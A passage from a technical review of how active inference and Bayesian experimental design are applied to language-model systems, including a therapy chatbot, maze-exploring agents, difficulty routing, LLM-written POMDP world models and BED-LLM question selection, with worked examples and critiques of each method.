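Shusterman, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *An Active Inference Strategy for Prompting Reliable Responses from Large Language Models*, use active inference as an analogy. They built a chatbot, the Virtual Sleep Coach, for cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, a structured treatment that teaches patients habits such as using the bed only for sleep and getting up when they can't sleep. The chatbot retrieves passages from therapists' manuals and gives them to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, which drafts an answer in the role of therapist. The same model, with a different prompt, then acts as supervisor and either approves the draft or replaces it with its own answer. The patient sees only the final version.

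In one example, a patient asks how to stop worrying, and the therapist drafts a reply about sleep habits, such as leaving the bedroom and hiding the clock. The supervisor objects that this doesn't answer the question and suggests challenging negative thoughts and setting aside a fixed time of day for worrying. The supervisor had no instruction to attend to the patient's intentions.

Shusterman and colleagues compare the therapist to the brain's predictions and the supervisor to the correction of those predictions by sensory evidence. They conjecture that language models handle the two roles well because human writing already reflects both. The system has no generative model, no belief over hidden states and no free energy. The comparison also fails on the point most important to the theory. In active inference the correction comes from the world, but here it comes from a second reading by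 the same model, which has the same gaps in its knowledge, and neither role observes whether the patient slept.

To test the chatbot, two clinical psychologists wrote 100 patient questions, ten about the introduction to the therapy and fifteen for each of six sessions. Each question received three answers: one from the chatbot, one that an experienced therapist meant to be appropriate, and one that a therapist made deliberately bad. Two expert therapists rated the answers without knowing where each came from. Each scored the 150 answers to 50 of the questions, on a scale from 1 (potentially harmful) to 5 (consistent with expert therapy).

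| Source of the answer | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with supervisor | 4.33 | 0.88 |
| Therapist, appropriate | 4.07 | 0.83 |
| Therapist, deliberately inappropriate | 1.85 | 0.92 |

The chatbot's lead over the appropriate human answers was just significant (p = 0.044). Its answers were much longer, averaging about 420 characters against 244. Once Shusterman and colleagues controlled for length, the difference disappeared (p = 0.895), while length still predicted the ratings. This suggests that the raters liked the chatbot's answers about as much as a therapist's, and liked long answers. The result is respectable for an open model that was already ageing, but it covers only written replies to questions that psychologists invented, and each reply had only one rater.

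We can't tell from the study whether the supervisor helped, because nobody rated the therapist's drafts on their own. The high ratings could be due to the manuals, the language model or the supervisor. This is worth checking because Shusterman and colleagues cite research in which a language model did worse when it critiqued its own plans, because the checker produced false positives.

### Two agents in a maze

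A third system falls between these two, calculating a value for free energy without a generative model. *Orchestrator* (Beckenbauer, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) has language models explore mazes. Two agents look for the exit at the same time, each seeing only its immediate surroundings. They follow a preset routine of looking around, choosing a direction and marking dead ends. Another language model, the orchestrator, reads reports on both agents, corrects wrongly marked dead ends and sends each agent advice.

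After every step, the program gives each agent a score that Beckenbauer and colleagues call its variational free energy:

F = U − C

U is meant to capture information gain. The program calculates it from the entropy of the words in the agent's message, which measures how varied the wording is. C is the average of five penalties: for failed moves, few new positions, backtracking, handling of dead ends, and going back and forth. The program raises or lowers the weights for exploring, moving efficiently, coordinating with the other agent and turning back, depending on whether U is above 0.6 and C is above 0.4. It then uses these weights to score each direction and puts the scores into the agent's prompt.

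Beckenbauer and colleagues say they cannot read a prior or a likelihood out of the language model, so they assume a uniform prior and replace the likelihood with the penalties, which leaves little of the original quantity. Varied wording does not show how much of the maze an agent has seen, and an agent that rambles would look well informed. As published, U is the negative of an entropy, so it can never be above 0.6, and the program they ran must have used a different convention. The published dead-end penalty is also reversed, since it is largest for an agent that never revisits a dead end. A higher score is better here, whereas the theory favors lower free energy.

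The results, in numbers of successful runs, are these:

| Set-up | Easy (12 × 12) | Medium (18 × 18) | Hard (25 × 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano alone | 11 of 34 | 10 of 33 | not run |
| GPT-4.1-nano with score | 10 of 10 | 26 of 36 | 22 of 26 |
| GPT-4.1-nano with score and orchestrator | not run | 25 of 25 | 23 of 32 |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 0 of 10 | 0 of 11 | not run |
| GPT-5-nano with score | 10 of 10 | 20 of 25 | 23 of 36 |
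| GPT-5-nano with score and orchestrator | not run | 20 of 24 | 23 of 30 |

The agents with the score did far better than those without it, by too wide a margin to be chance. The orchestrator's effect is much less clear. It helped GPT-4.1-nano on medium mazes, but on hard ones the model succeeded less often with the orchestrator (72%) than without it (85%). Beckenbauer and colleagues suggest that extra advice may overload a small model in a complex maze, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be noise.

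It is hard to say what made the difference, because several things changed at once. As the paper describes it, the baseline has one agent and the other set-ups have two, and a run succeeds if either agent escapes. If one agent escapes 30% of the time, at least one of two such agents acting independently would escape 51% of the time. The scored agents' prompts also list unexplored openings, the other agent's recent positions and a numerical preference for each direction. An agent that gets stuck can call a tool that finds the shortest way back to the nearest unexplored opening and chooses every move until the agent arrives, so ordinary search code does much of the navigation. No set-up kept this help while removing the free energy score or holding the weights fixed. The experiment therefore supports giving small language models a map and directions, but does not show whether the score adds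 anything.

### Routing questions by difficulty

The controller in *ODAR* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the most widely tested of the newer ones. It decides how much computation to use on each question, with GPT-5.1 as a fast agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a slow one. The fast agent gives one answer to an easy question. For a medium question, the slow agent checks the fast agent's answer. For a hard one, the slow agent writes five more answers, and the system picks from all six.

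Ma and colleagues write down an expected free energy for each of these three paths and then say that it would take too much computation to evaluate, since the system would have to simulate every possible outcome. In its place they train a small estimator that gives each question a difficulty d between 0 and 1. It learns from this target:

d = 0.5 × (relative time that people need) + 0.5 × (failure rate of the fast agent)

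A question that takes people half as long as the slowest one in the set, and that the fast agent gets wrong 60% of the time, has a target difficulty of 0.55. Questions below 0.3 take the easy path and those at 0.7 or above take the hard path. This one falls between them, so it would go to the slow agent for a check. The estimator is a weighted sum of 24 features of the question's structure, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. Ma and colleagues chose structural features because estimators based on meaning tended to rely on subject keywords.

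The paper describes the estimator as amortised inference, which normally means training a network to produce quickly what a slow calculation would give. This estimator is instead trained on an average of two sensible measures of difficulty. That average scores the question, whereas expected free energy would score each path separately. The printed formula for G also adds the information gain where it should subtract it, so a router that minimised G would favour the path from which it learned least. The error has no practical effect because the system never evaluates the formula.

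The choice among the six answers works in a similar way. Ma and colleagues start from variational free energy and arrive at a score that adds the average improbability of the answer's text, under the model that wrote it, to a tenth of the variance in that improbability. They adjust the score so that they can compare two different models. The score measures confidence and contains no belief about a hidden state.

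The system averaged 89.6% across 23 benchmarks, 6.0 points above the best competing method of using extra computation. It scored 98.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 54.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. About 41% of questions took the easy path, 35% the medium and 24% the hard one, for an average of 2.55 model calls per question. Self-consistency, which asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, uses five calls in Ma and colleagues' comparison. A version with open models scored 84.4% and cut computing costs by 82% compared with self-consistency. These are good engineering results and good evidence that a system should use more computation on harder questions, but they do not depend on the paper's free-energy framing.

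Other recent work keeps expected free energy as the score of each action. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) derives such a score for a chatbot choosing what to do next in a conversation. The score depends on how uncertain the chatbot expects to be about the user after hearing the reply, and on how far the expected reply falls short of a preferred one. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, apply the idea to any step that gathers information before an agent commits itself, such as asking the user, calling a tool or trying out a prompt. The agent needs a belief about the task, a model of what each step could reveal, and a statement of which final outcomes matter.

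They also add a price, which Prakki's controller lacks. If the agent has no preference among the possible replies, then gathering information is worthwhile only when

expected information gain > λ × cost

where λ says how many nats a unit of cost must buy. In the earlier example of the faulty machine, the test had an expected gain of 0.368 nats when the agent was undecided and 0.080 when it was 95% sure. If a test costs the equivalent of 0.2 nats, the agent should run it in the first case and skip it in the second. When the agent knows what a mistake would cost, Dutta and colleagues replace information gain with the expected drop in that loss. This is a better guide, because some information is interesting and changes no decision. In their simplest setting, where answers are never wrong and beliefs are exact, free energy is computed in the full sense, and there it reduces to expected information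 gain.

### Whether a simpler method would do

A bandit algorithm learns which of several options scores best by trying them. A common version rates each option by its average score so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the option is tried more. The bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of trials and n is the number for that option. If one prompt has averaged 0.70 over 20 trials and the only other prompt has averaged 0.65 over 4, their ratings are 1.26 and 1.91. The algorithm tries the second prompt next because its average is still uncertain after so few trials.

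Prakki's problem is almost exactly a bandit problem. The prompt state is whichever prompt the controller chose last, so there is hardly anything hidden to infer. The model treats the 33 combinations as unrelated, and trying one doesn't change how another will score. The A arrays are close to the tables of past scores that a bandit algorithm keeps, and the information gain about the model's parameters encourages exploration, as the shrinking bonus does. A bandit algorithm would therefore probably do the same job, with one formula replacing the preferences, two precision settings, starting counts and learning rate that somebody has to choose. A small experiment could test this by giving both controllers the same questions with known answers and the same number of calls, and comparing them with a random choice of prompts and the best single prompt.

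A simple program could explore the mazes by following each corridor to its end and backing out of dead ends, which takes at most two moves per open tile. Beckenbauer and colleagues allowed 2.5 steps per tile, so if a step is a move, this program would solve every maze without a language model. They were studying how agents coordinate, and the mazes stand in for messier tasks, but mazes this easy make it hard to tell what the active inference component contributed.

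For routing, the estimator that Ma and colleagues trained is already the simple method. *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (2026) retrieves records of earlier experience to make a related choice between a plain language model and a slower agent. It reports higher accuracy than the plain model and much shorter running times than the agent alone. A contextual bandit could also choose among the three paths, using features of the question, and would keep learning from its results, while Ma and colleagues fix their thresholds in advance.

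Dutta and colleagues present active inference as a compact way to design agents that choose their own evidence, and explicitly not as a rival to reinforcement learning. They note that reinforcement learning can include bonuses for information, and that information-directed sampling, a bandit method, weighs the expected loss of reward from a choice against the information it provides.

A plain bandit algorithm fails on one kind of task, where the informative action yields no reward by itself. Testing the faulty machine never repairs it, so an algorithm that tracks only the average reward of each action would stop testing, guess which part to repair, and be right half the time. Expected free energy also counts the value of the information the test provides. A bandit could handle the task if "test, then repair whichever part the test shows to be faulty" were a single option, but it would need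 many similar machines to learn that option's average reward, whereas an agent with a good model can work out the option's value for a machine it encounters only once.

An active inference controller is most useful when tasks rarely repeat, gathering information is a separate step from acting, and someone can supply a reliable model of what each step would reveal. Choosing among 33 fixed prompts meets none of these conditions. Deciding whether to ask a patient another question before recommending a treatment might meet the first two, but the third is by far the hardest to satisfy.

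## Language models that write the agent's model for it

Several research groups now have a language model write the agent's model of what each step would reveal, while a conventional program does the inference and planning. In the discrete model's terms, the language model fills in A, B, C and D but never chooses an action.

### A patent on describing an agent in words

In August 2025 VERSES AI, whose researchers helped to build the game-playing agent AXIOM, received US patent 12,393,581 B2. Petersen, Heins and colleagues (2025), in *Method and system for specifying an active inference based agent*, describe a system that builds an agent from a user's text. The 13 inventors include Friston and Tschantz. The first claim covers these steps:

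1. A user describes in ordinary language the things that the agent will deal with.
2. A language model, or any other software that can do the job, translates the description into vectors.
3. The vectors go into a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the links between them. A format called the Hyperspatial Modeling Language fixes which fields each entity has.
4. The parameters of the agent's model map the entities in the graph.
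5. Active inference software computes an expected free energy and scores the available policies, and the agent controls a physical or virtual device.

The claim provides functions for reading, changing and deleting entries, so a user could correct a wrong description. It has no step that reports the agent's beliefs or chosen policy to the user in words.

VERSES (2025) announced the patent as a new approach to designing models of a domain and as part of its commercial strategy. But an inventor can obtain a patent without measuring how well the design works. Step 4 is the hardest part. If a user types that a test is "usually right", the system has to turn "usually" into a number in the A array, and the claim does not specify how.

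The division of labour suits Friston's side of the missing-loop argument, because the language model only translates while the active inference agent acts and observes. The accuracy of the translation, which researchers can measure, then matters more than whether the language model understands the text.

### Writing the model as a program

Most tests of this idea come from outside active inference, where engineers call the same kind of model a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its starting distribution corresponds to D, its transition model to B and its observation model to A, and a reward function is used in place of C.

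Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, had a language model write each of the four parts as a short program. One of their tasks is a standard puzzle in which one door hides a tiger and another hides a treasure, and the agent can listen before opening either. In the correct observation program, one line gives listening an 85% chance of correctly indicating which door hides the tiger, and anyone who can read code can find and question that number.

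Their system, POMDP Coder, starts with ten demonstrations by people and a code interface, also written by people, that names the possible states, actions and observations. It then works as follows:

1. The language model sees a few recorded examples and drafts each program.
2. The system runs the draft and measures its coverage, the share of recorded outcomes to which the draft gives any probability above zero.
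3. The language model sees outcomes that its draft could not produce, and repairs the code. A bandit method decides which draft to repair next, favouring those with high coverage.
4. A planner uses the finished programs to choose actions, and updates its belief after each observation.
5. When the episode ends, its record joins the data and the repairs continue.

Step 2 compares the programs with the true hidden states, so the system must be able to look up those states after an episode ends.

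The planner adds up a cost for each step of a possible plan:

cost = −(expected reward) − λ ln P(observation) + α × (entropy of the new belief) + action cost

The reward term resembles pragmatic value, and the entropy term penalises plans that leave the agent uncertain, much as expected free energy does. The planner searches as if it could choose which observation it receives, and the λ term stops it from relying on unlikely favourable ones. Curtis and colleagues set α to 0 in every simulated task and to 1 on their robot, so the planner's score did not reward information for its own sake in the simulations.

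The simulated tasks were the tiger puzzle, a problem about sampling rocks, and five small grid worlds. In the grid worlds, the agent sees only part of the grid and must reach a goal, in some cases past lava or a locked door. POMDP Coder matched or beat every method it was compared with on all seven tasks. The same kind of language model, when it chose actions directly, often got stuck in loops. A table of probabilities calculated from counts in the demonstrations failed because the tasks had far more possible starting positions than ten demonstrations could cover.

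Demonstrations by other people and the agent's own experience each filled gaps in the other, which bears on the missing-loop argument. A version of the agent that learned only from demonstrations missed events that no demonstrator had caused, and it walked into lava because its model did not include dying there. Another version, which learned only from its own actions, seldom discovered that a key opens the door, because its random actions rarely led it to use one.

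The language model was much better at writing transition programs than starting distributions. Its transition programs covered every recorded outcome in all seven tasks, usually after two or three drafts. In the locked-door task, its starting distributions covered 88% of the examples it had learned from, but only 24% of those held back for testing. The difference makes sense because general knowledge includes how keys and doors work, but not where a puzzle's designer chooses to put the key.

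### Learning without seeing the hidden states

With a real machine, the hidden states are not available at the end of each day. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that they are. Da Costa, whose work on active inference came up earlier, is one of the lead authors. The paper's system, Pinductor, also begins with ten demonstrations and a list of what a state contains, such as the agent's position and the object it is carrying, but the records hold only actions, observations, rewards and whether the episode ended.

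To score a draft, Pinductor samples many possible hidden states and moves each one forward using the draft's rules. It compares the observation each state predicts with the real one, gives more weight to the states that predicted well, and averages the log probability of the real observations over the weighted states. This average is the accuracy term of variational free energy. The score omits the complexity term, and that should matter in principle. A draft whose hidden state can jump anywhere at any moment will usually have some sampled state that fits, so it can score well on accuracy although it predicts almost nothing.

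Pinductor also looks for situations where the drafts written so far disagree about what happens next. If two of four drafts predict that a door opens and two that it stays shut, the disagreement scores 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pinductor shows the language model the largest disagreements when the model revises its code. An active inference agent could also choose actions that would settle them, since Friston and colleagues include information about which model is right among the kinds of information they score. Pinductor's planner looks only for information about the hidden state, under the one draft it has selected.

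Pinductor and POMDP Coder each played three further episodes to improve their models, and Six and colleagues then measured performance over ten runs of three episodes. In the grid worlds, Pinductor did about as well as POMDP Coder, which had access to the hidden states. It also did about as well as DreamerV3, the reinforcement learning system that AXIOM was tested against, which had trained for 1,000 episodes. DreamerV3 did better than Pinductor in two of the grid worlds and worse in one.

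Without the repair loop, and with only one request to the language model, the agent reached the goal in 8% of episodes in the lava world, compared with 83% for the full system. In a world with four rooms, the figures were 5% and 80%. A verbal description may be enough when people have already written down the rules. In *PIANIST*, Li, Xing and colleagues had a language model write a world model from a game's description alone, for a search program to plan with, and report that this worked well in two games.

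Pinductor won 60% of episodes in a block-stacking game, while POMDP Coder won all of them. The true model won 97% with Pinductor's filter and planner, so having to infer the hidden state during play explains only a small part of the gap. Six and colleagues trace the rest to one rule, about what the gripper does at the edge of the row. The demonstrations fitted more than one version of this rule, and further play did not reliably correct it.

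Success also depended partly on chance. Six and colleagues sent the language model the same request for the block game 50 times, and it returned an exactly correct model 36% of the time. At that rate, three independent attempts would include at least one correct model about 74% of the time. But sampling more drafts helps only if the system can recognise the right one, and it cannot do that from the score when several versions fit the data equally well.

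### Telling a robot where to look

Curtis and colleagues also tried POMDP Coder on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot that had to find an apple and pick it up. In a small room the apple was always on one of three drawer cabinets, and in a large lobby it was on one of five round tables. After ten demonstrations, the language model wrote a starting distribution that put the apple only on top of furniture of the right type. They compared this robot with one whose starting belief was spread evenly over the whole area.

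The robot that started with an even belief found the apple in all ten runs in the small room and in eight of ten in the lobby. Its average discounted reward in the small room was 0.68, which corresponds to finding the apple in about 19 steps. A better starting belief could save time there but could not raise the success rate. Curtis and colleagues report that their robot did search more efficiently. The saving came partly from the demonstrations, which all showed the apple on the same type of furniture. The language model turned those few examples into a general rule.

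Other designs give the language model a smaller role. In *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection* (2026), the language model only estimates how likely each container is to hold the object, and a planner uses the estimates to order the search. The planner removes each container from the list once the robot has looked inside, so a bad estimate only makes the search longer, and the robot still eventually finds the object if it is in one of the containers.

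These planners are not active inference agents, although an active inference robot could use the same estimates as its D array. VERSES includes robots that rearrange objects in Habitat, Meta's simulated home environment, in its list of *active inference research*. The company's own headline claim is that these robots outperform others without pre-training. The claim does not cover taking goals or likely locations from a language model.

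### A test that is less reliable than the model says

The repair problem from the background section shows what happens when the language model gets a number wrong. Suppose it lists the two parts, the repairs and the test correctly, but writes the test's reliability as 0.99, when the truth is 0.9. The agent is undecided and the test points to the pump. Its belief that the pump is at fault becomes

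(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

and the correct belief is 0.90. The agent expects one repair in a hundred to fail, and in fact one in ten will.

With the preferences used earlier, the mistake is harmless at this point. Repairing the pump scores 0.512 and testing again scores 1.568, so the agent repairs, as it would with the right number. The mistake becomes expensive when failures cost more, for example when a wrong repair costs $100 and a test costs $2. The overconfident agent expects to lose only $1 by repairing at once, less than the price of a test, so it repairs. Its true expected loss is $10. An agent with the right number would keep testing until one part was two readings ahead, for an expected further cost of $4.10.

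Counting corrects the entry. Each successful repair shows where the fault was, and therefore whether the reading was right. The agent can treat the language model's figure as if it summarised some number of earlier tests, w, and add the real ones:

estimated reliability = (0.99 × w + correct readings) / (w + all readings)

If 90% of the real readings are correct, the estimate changes like this:

| Weight given to the language model's figure (w) | After 20 tests | After 100 tests | After 1,000 tests |
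|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tests | 0.930 | 0.908 | 0.901 |
| 100 tests | 0.975 | 0.945 | 0.908 |
| 1,000 tests | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.945 |

The result depends heavily on w, which somebody has to choose, because the 0.99 in the program could have come from a thousand trials or from a guess. A low weight seems sensible for a number that a language model made up. Prakki's controller, by contrast, gives too little weight to earlier information, because its learning rate lets one observation outweigh everything before it.

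The agent can learn about the test's reliability even if nobody ever opens the machine. Two tests of the same machine should disagree about 2% of the time if the reliability is 0.99, and 18% of the time if it is 0.9, so frequent disagreements expose the error. But a test that is right only 10% of the time would also disagree with itself 18% of the time, so the agent can't distinguish a good test from one with its labels swapped using the readings alone. It can do so with the language model's general knowledge that people sell tests that are right more often than wrong. The data also left the gripper rule in the block game unresolved, but there the language model's knowledge did not reliably fill the gap.

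Neither tested system is well suited to catching this error. POMDP Coder's coverage score checks only whether each recorded outcome was possible. A program that models a test as 99% accurate gets full marks because it allows for both right and wrong readings, but so does a program that models the test as a coin toss, which would make the test worthless. In practice the system estimates coverage by running the program repeatedly, so a 1% outcome may not turn up, which can trigger a repair by accident. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that their score encourages distributions that are too broad. They tried measures that compare whole distributions, but found them more prone to overfitting and harder for the language model to interpret. Pinductor's score is also a poor guide to how reliable a sensor is, because the researchers choose how heavily a wrong prediction counts.

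The obvious remedy is to let the language model write the structure and to estimate the numbers from counts. Curtis and colleagues suggest a step in this direction as future work. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds a world model as a weighted product of many small programs, for environments more complex than grid worlds. Such weights can be fitted to data without rewriting the code.

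### A fault that is missing from the list

Counts can correct any number in the model, but they cannot add a row that the language model left out. Suppose the machine can also fail because of a blown fuse, but the model lists only the pump and the valve. When the fuse blows, the test points to the pump or the valve at random.

The test points to the pump. The agent repairs the pump and then the valve, but the machine stays broken. If the right repair always works in the agent's model, this outcome has zero probability in every state the model includes, so Bayes' rule can't update the agent's beliefs. That failure is at least a crude warning that the model is wrong.

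A more cautious model is worse in this respect. If it gives the right repair a 95% chance of working, then after the first failure the agent is 69% confident that the valve is at fault. After the second, it is 90% confident that the pump is at fault, as it was at the start, and it will keep alternating between the two indefinitely. If it also learns by counting outcomes, it will conclude that repairs often fail and lower the 95% figure, which was correct, when the actual problem is the missing fuse.

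The total surprise, however, grows by 3.0 nats with every round of two failed repairs. An agent can use this if its model includes a third state, "something else". If that state starts with a probability of only 5%, the agent would be 51% sure of it after one round and 95% sure after two. It would then know to call someone, even though it could not tell that the fuse had blown.

Some systems can revise their structure, as AXIOM does when it adds components, and a language model could do something similar by proposing a new state whenever surprise stays high. POMDP Coder and Pinductor both return their failures to the language model, but they let it rewrite only the rules. People write the list of what a state can contain, and that list stays fixed. The results therefore show that a language model can describe how known variables behave, but not whether it can choose the right variables. Six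 and colleagues found that replacing the class names in that list with meaningless ones made no detectable difference to the programs, but people had already decided which facts the list should include.

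## Choosing questions by expected information gain with a language model's own probabilities

The programs in POMDP Coder and Pinductor need a fixed list of everything that can vary, which is hard to write for a question like what films somebody enjoys. The alternative is to drop the program and sample the language model for both hypotheses about the hidden fact and the answers each hypothesis would produce.

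Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, describe a system that uses a language model's own probabilities to choose questions by expected information gain. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that chooses experiments by how much each is expected to teach. The system adds a short calculation outside the language model without changing the model's weights. They tested it on the game Twenty Questions and on finding out people's taste in films.

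### How BED-LLM picks a question

In Twenty Questions, one turn goes like this:

1. The program asks the language model for a varied list of candidates that fit the answers so far, and aims for at least 15. It also keeps any candidates from the previous turn that still fit.
2. For each candidate, the language model estimates how probable the answers already received would have been. If any of them has a probability below 0.2, the program discards the candidate. All the survivors get equal weight.
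3. The language model sees the survivors and proposes 15 questions that should divide them roughly in half.
4. For each question, the language model gives the probability of each answer under each candidate. The program averages these and calculates the entropy of the result, which measures how unpredictable the answer is.
5. The program then calculates the entropy of the answer under each candidate separately, averages those values, and subtracts them from the result of step 4.
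6. The program asks the question with the highest remaining value and adds the answer to the record.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to this formula:

expected information gain of question x ≈ H[ average of P(y | θ, x) ] − average of H[ P(y | θ, x) ]

Here θ is a candidate, y is an answer, both averages run over the candidates, and H is entropy, the average of −ln P.

Step 5 removes questions whose answers would be hard to predict even if the target were known. People's favourite ice cream is hard to guess, but learning it doesn't help predict which films they like. Choudhury and colleagues also imagine a game in which the candidates are famous men born in the twentieth century. Nobody could predict whether the man prefers thrash metal to death metal, and learning who he was would barely help. In their illustrative figures, that question has a gain of 0.01, while "Is this person European?" has a gain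 of 0.80.

The order of the steps matters too, because a language model can give different results depending on whether we draw a candidate and then its answer, or an answer and then a candidate that fits it. In a proper probability model, the two orders are equivalent, but with a language model the designers have to pick one. Choudhury and colleagues start from the candidate because a multiple-choice answer takes one token, whose probability they can usually read directly from the model. The probability of a whole paragraph about somebody's taste depends heavily on its wording, so it is a poor measure of uncertainty.

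### Eight animals

Suppose eight animals are left, all equally likely. The table compares four questions, in nats.

| Question | Unpredictability of the answer | What would remain if we knew the animal | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it live in water? (certainly yes for four, no for four) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Is it an otter? (yes for one, no for seven) | 0.377 | 0 | 0.377 |
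| Is it dangerous? (90% yes for four, 10% yes for four) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Does it like music? (50% yes for all eight) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The uncertainty at the start is ln 8 = 2.079 nats, so three questions that each split the remaining animals evenly will identify the animal. "Is it an otter?" usually eliminates only one animal. The question about danger splits the animals evenly, but its answers are unreliable, so its gain is slightly lower than the otter question's. The danger question has the same gain as the 90% reliable test on the faulty machine because the calculation is the same.

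### The epistemic half of expected free energy

BED-LLM's score is the epistemic value in expected free energy under another name. Let the candidate be the hidden state s, the question the policy, and the answer the observation o. Bayes' rule says that Q(s | o) / Q(s) = P(o | s) / Q(o), and therefore

E[ ln Q(s | o) − ln Q(s) ] = E[ ln P(o | s) − ln Q(o) ] = H[ Q(o) ] − E[ H[ P(o | s) ] ]

The left side is epistemic value, and the right side is what BED-LLM calculates in steps 4 and 5. The equality assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. BED-LLM instead draws new candidates and filters them, so its score is the gain a Bayesian would expect, which may differ from the actual change in its list of candidates. Choudhury and colleagues discuss this mismatch and argue that filtering is closer to Bayes' rule than simply putting the answers in the prompt.

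BED-LLM scores questions by expected information gain and leaves out pragmatic value, the other half of expected free energy. An active inference agent that found every answer equally desirable would rank questions the same way. The omission matters at the end of the game, because once only one candidate animal is left, no question is expected to yield any information, and information gain alone would not lead the program to name the animal. Choudhury and colleagues therefore added a rule that makes the program guess at that point.

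A preference for winning would make the rule unnecessary. Suppose only an otter and a fox are left. "Does it live in water?" and "Is it an otter?" both have a gain of 0.693 nats, so BED-LLM scores them equally. If the agent's preferences give "correct guess" a probability of 0.6 and plain "yes" and "no" 0.2 each, the question about water has an expected free energy of 1.609 − 0.693 = 0.916. The guess has a lower one, 1.060 − 0.693 = 0.367, so the agent guesses and wins immediately half the time.

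Good results for BED-LLM are thus evidence that epistemic value is useful for choosing questions. They do not show how an agent should weigh information against its goals, and they do not favour active inference over ordinary statistics, which has used the same quantity since Dennis Lindley's work in 1956.

### Results on Twenty Questions

Choudhury and colleagues used three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities, and things. The questioner was given the category but not the list. A second language model was given the target and answered the questions. Six language models, all now old, acted as questioner, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. The table averages the six models' published success rates after 20 questions, in per cent.

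| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for the next question | 35.8 | 28.2 | 27.0 |
| Have it reason first, then ask | 43.7 | 41.2 | 33.7 |
| Choose the question that splits the candidates most evenly | 74.5 | 52.2 | 39.7 |
| BED-LLM | 85.5 | 74.3 | 52.3 |
| BED-LLM without the subtraction in step 5 | 76.2 | 54.7 | 42.0 |
| BED-LLM with the model picking from the proposed questions | 50.2 | 35.3 | 30.2 |
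| BED-LLM with uncertainty measured over candidates, not answers | 60.5 | 38.7 | 27.5 |
| BED-LLM with the model's raw, unfiltered beliefs | 33.3 | 29.3 | 17.8 |

BED-LLM had the highest success rate in all 18 combinations of model and category, and more than doubled the rate of direct prompting in ten of them. Some of its leads over the next best method were within the standard errors of three to five points, but leading in all 18 is unlikely to be due to chance. It still led when the questioner and answerer were different models, and when the game ran to 50 questions, although the gap had narrowed by then.

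The lower rows show which parts of the method improved the results. Given the same candidates and proposed questions, the formula was much better than the language model at picking the most informative question. The subtraction in step 5 added about 10 points for animals and things, and 20 for celebrities. Filtering mattered most. Without it, maximising information gain was no better on average than asking the model for a question, and it was clearly worse for things.

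BED-LLM took about two and a half hours to play the 100 animal games with Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 26 minutes for direct prompting and more than 41 hours for the version that measured uncertainty over candidates.

### Asking people about films

In the second test, the hidden fact was a paragraph describing a person's taste in films. OpenAI's o3 model wrote 200 such profiles from real ratings in the MovieLens database, and a language model answered questions as the person described. The questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions. After each answer, it recommended ten films, and the model playing the person scored them from 1 to 5.

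BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from direct prompting, but the advantage was smaller than in Twenty Questions. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the answerer were from different model families. Without the subtraction in step 5, the system did no better than direct prompting, probably because many questions about taste have unpredictable answers that reveal little about films. No people took part. The same kind of model answered the questions and scored the recommendations, so the test shows that BED-LLM can recover a written profile, but not whether real viewers would like the films.

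### What wrong beliefs do to the choice of question

An agent with wrong beliefs will misjudge how much a question can teach it. Choudhury and colleagues asked a model 200 separate times for a famous person who fitted the answers so far, and most of the replies named the same few people, such as Vincent van Gogh. In the example of the eight animals, this kind of overconfidence can reverse the ranking of the questions.

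Suppose the language model gives the otter a probability of 0.65 and each of the other seven animals 0.05, although all eight are equally likely. Under these probabilities, the expected information gain is 0.647 nats for "Is it an otter?" and only 0.500 for "Does it live in water?" The model will therefore ask about the otter, and seven times in eight this will leave seven animals, where the water question would have left four. BED-LLM avoids this by giving all the candidates equal weight, so it uses the language model's probabilities for answers but deliberately discards its probabilities for hypotheses.

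Beliefs that contradict earlier answers cause a different problem, because they can make a redundant question look informative. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had learned that the person was male and associated with civil rights, but its 15 candidates still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. With those two on the list, asking again whether the person is male would have an estimated information gain of 0.393 nats, more than the otter question in the example above, though the answer is already known. The filter in step 2 removed both women.

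Overconfidence also makes an agent stop asking questions too soon, as it did when the model overrated the test on the faulty machine. An agent that is 99% sure of one of two hypotheses can't expect to gain more than 0.056 nats of information from any question.

BED-LLM handles a missing hypothesis better than the agent whose model left out the blown fuse, because it draws new candidates every turn. An animal missing from the first list can still turn up later. BED-LLM can't recover if the language model never generates the animal, or wrongly rejects it as contradicting an earlier answer.

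### Are a language model's probabilities beliefs?

BED-LLM needs these repairs because the language model did not revise its hypotheses properly when new answers appeared in its prompt. This contradicts a popular account of in-context learning, in which a language model implicitly updates by Bayes' rule. The standard version of that account comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021).

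They start from the fact that a document has a consistent theme. Somebody predicting the next word of a short biography does better after working out that it is a biography, in which a nationality tends to follow a name. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" gives the same clue. Xie and colleagues call the hidden theme a concept, and write the prediction as an average over concepts:

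P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

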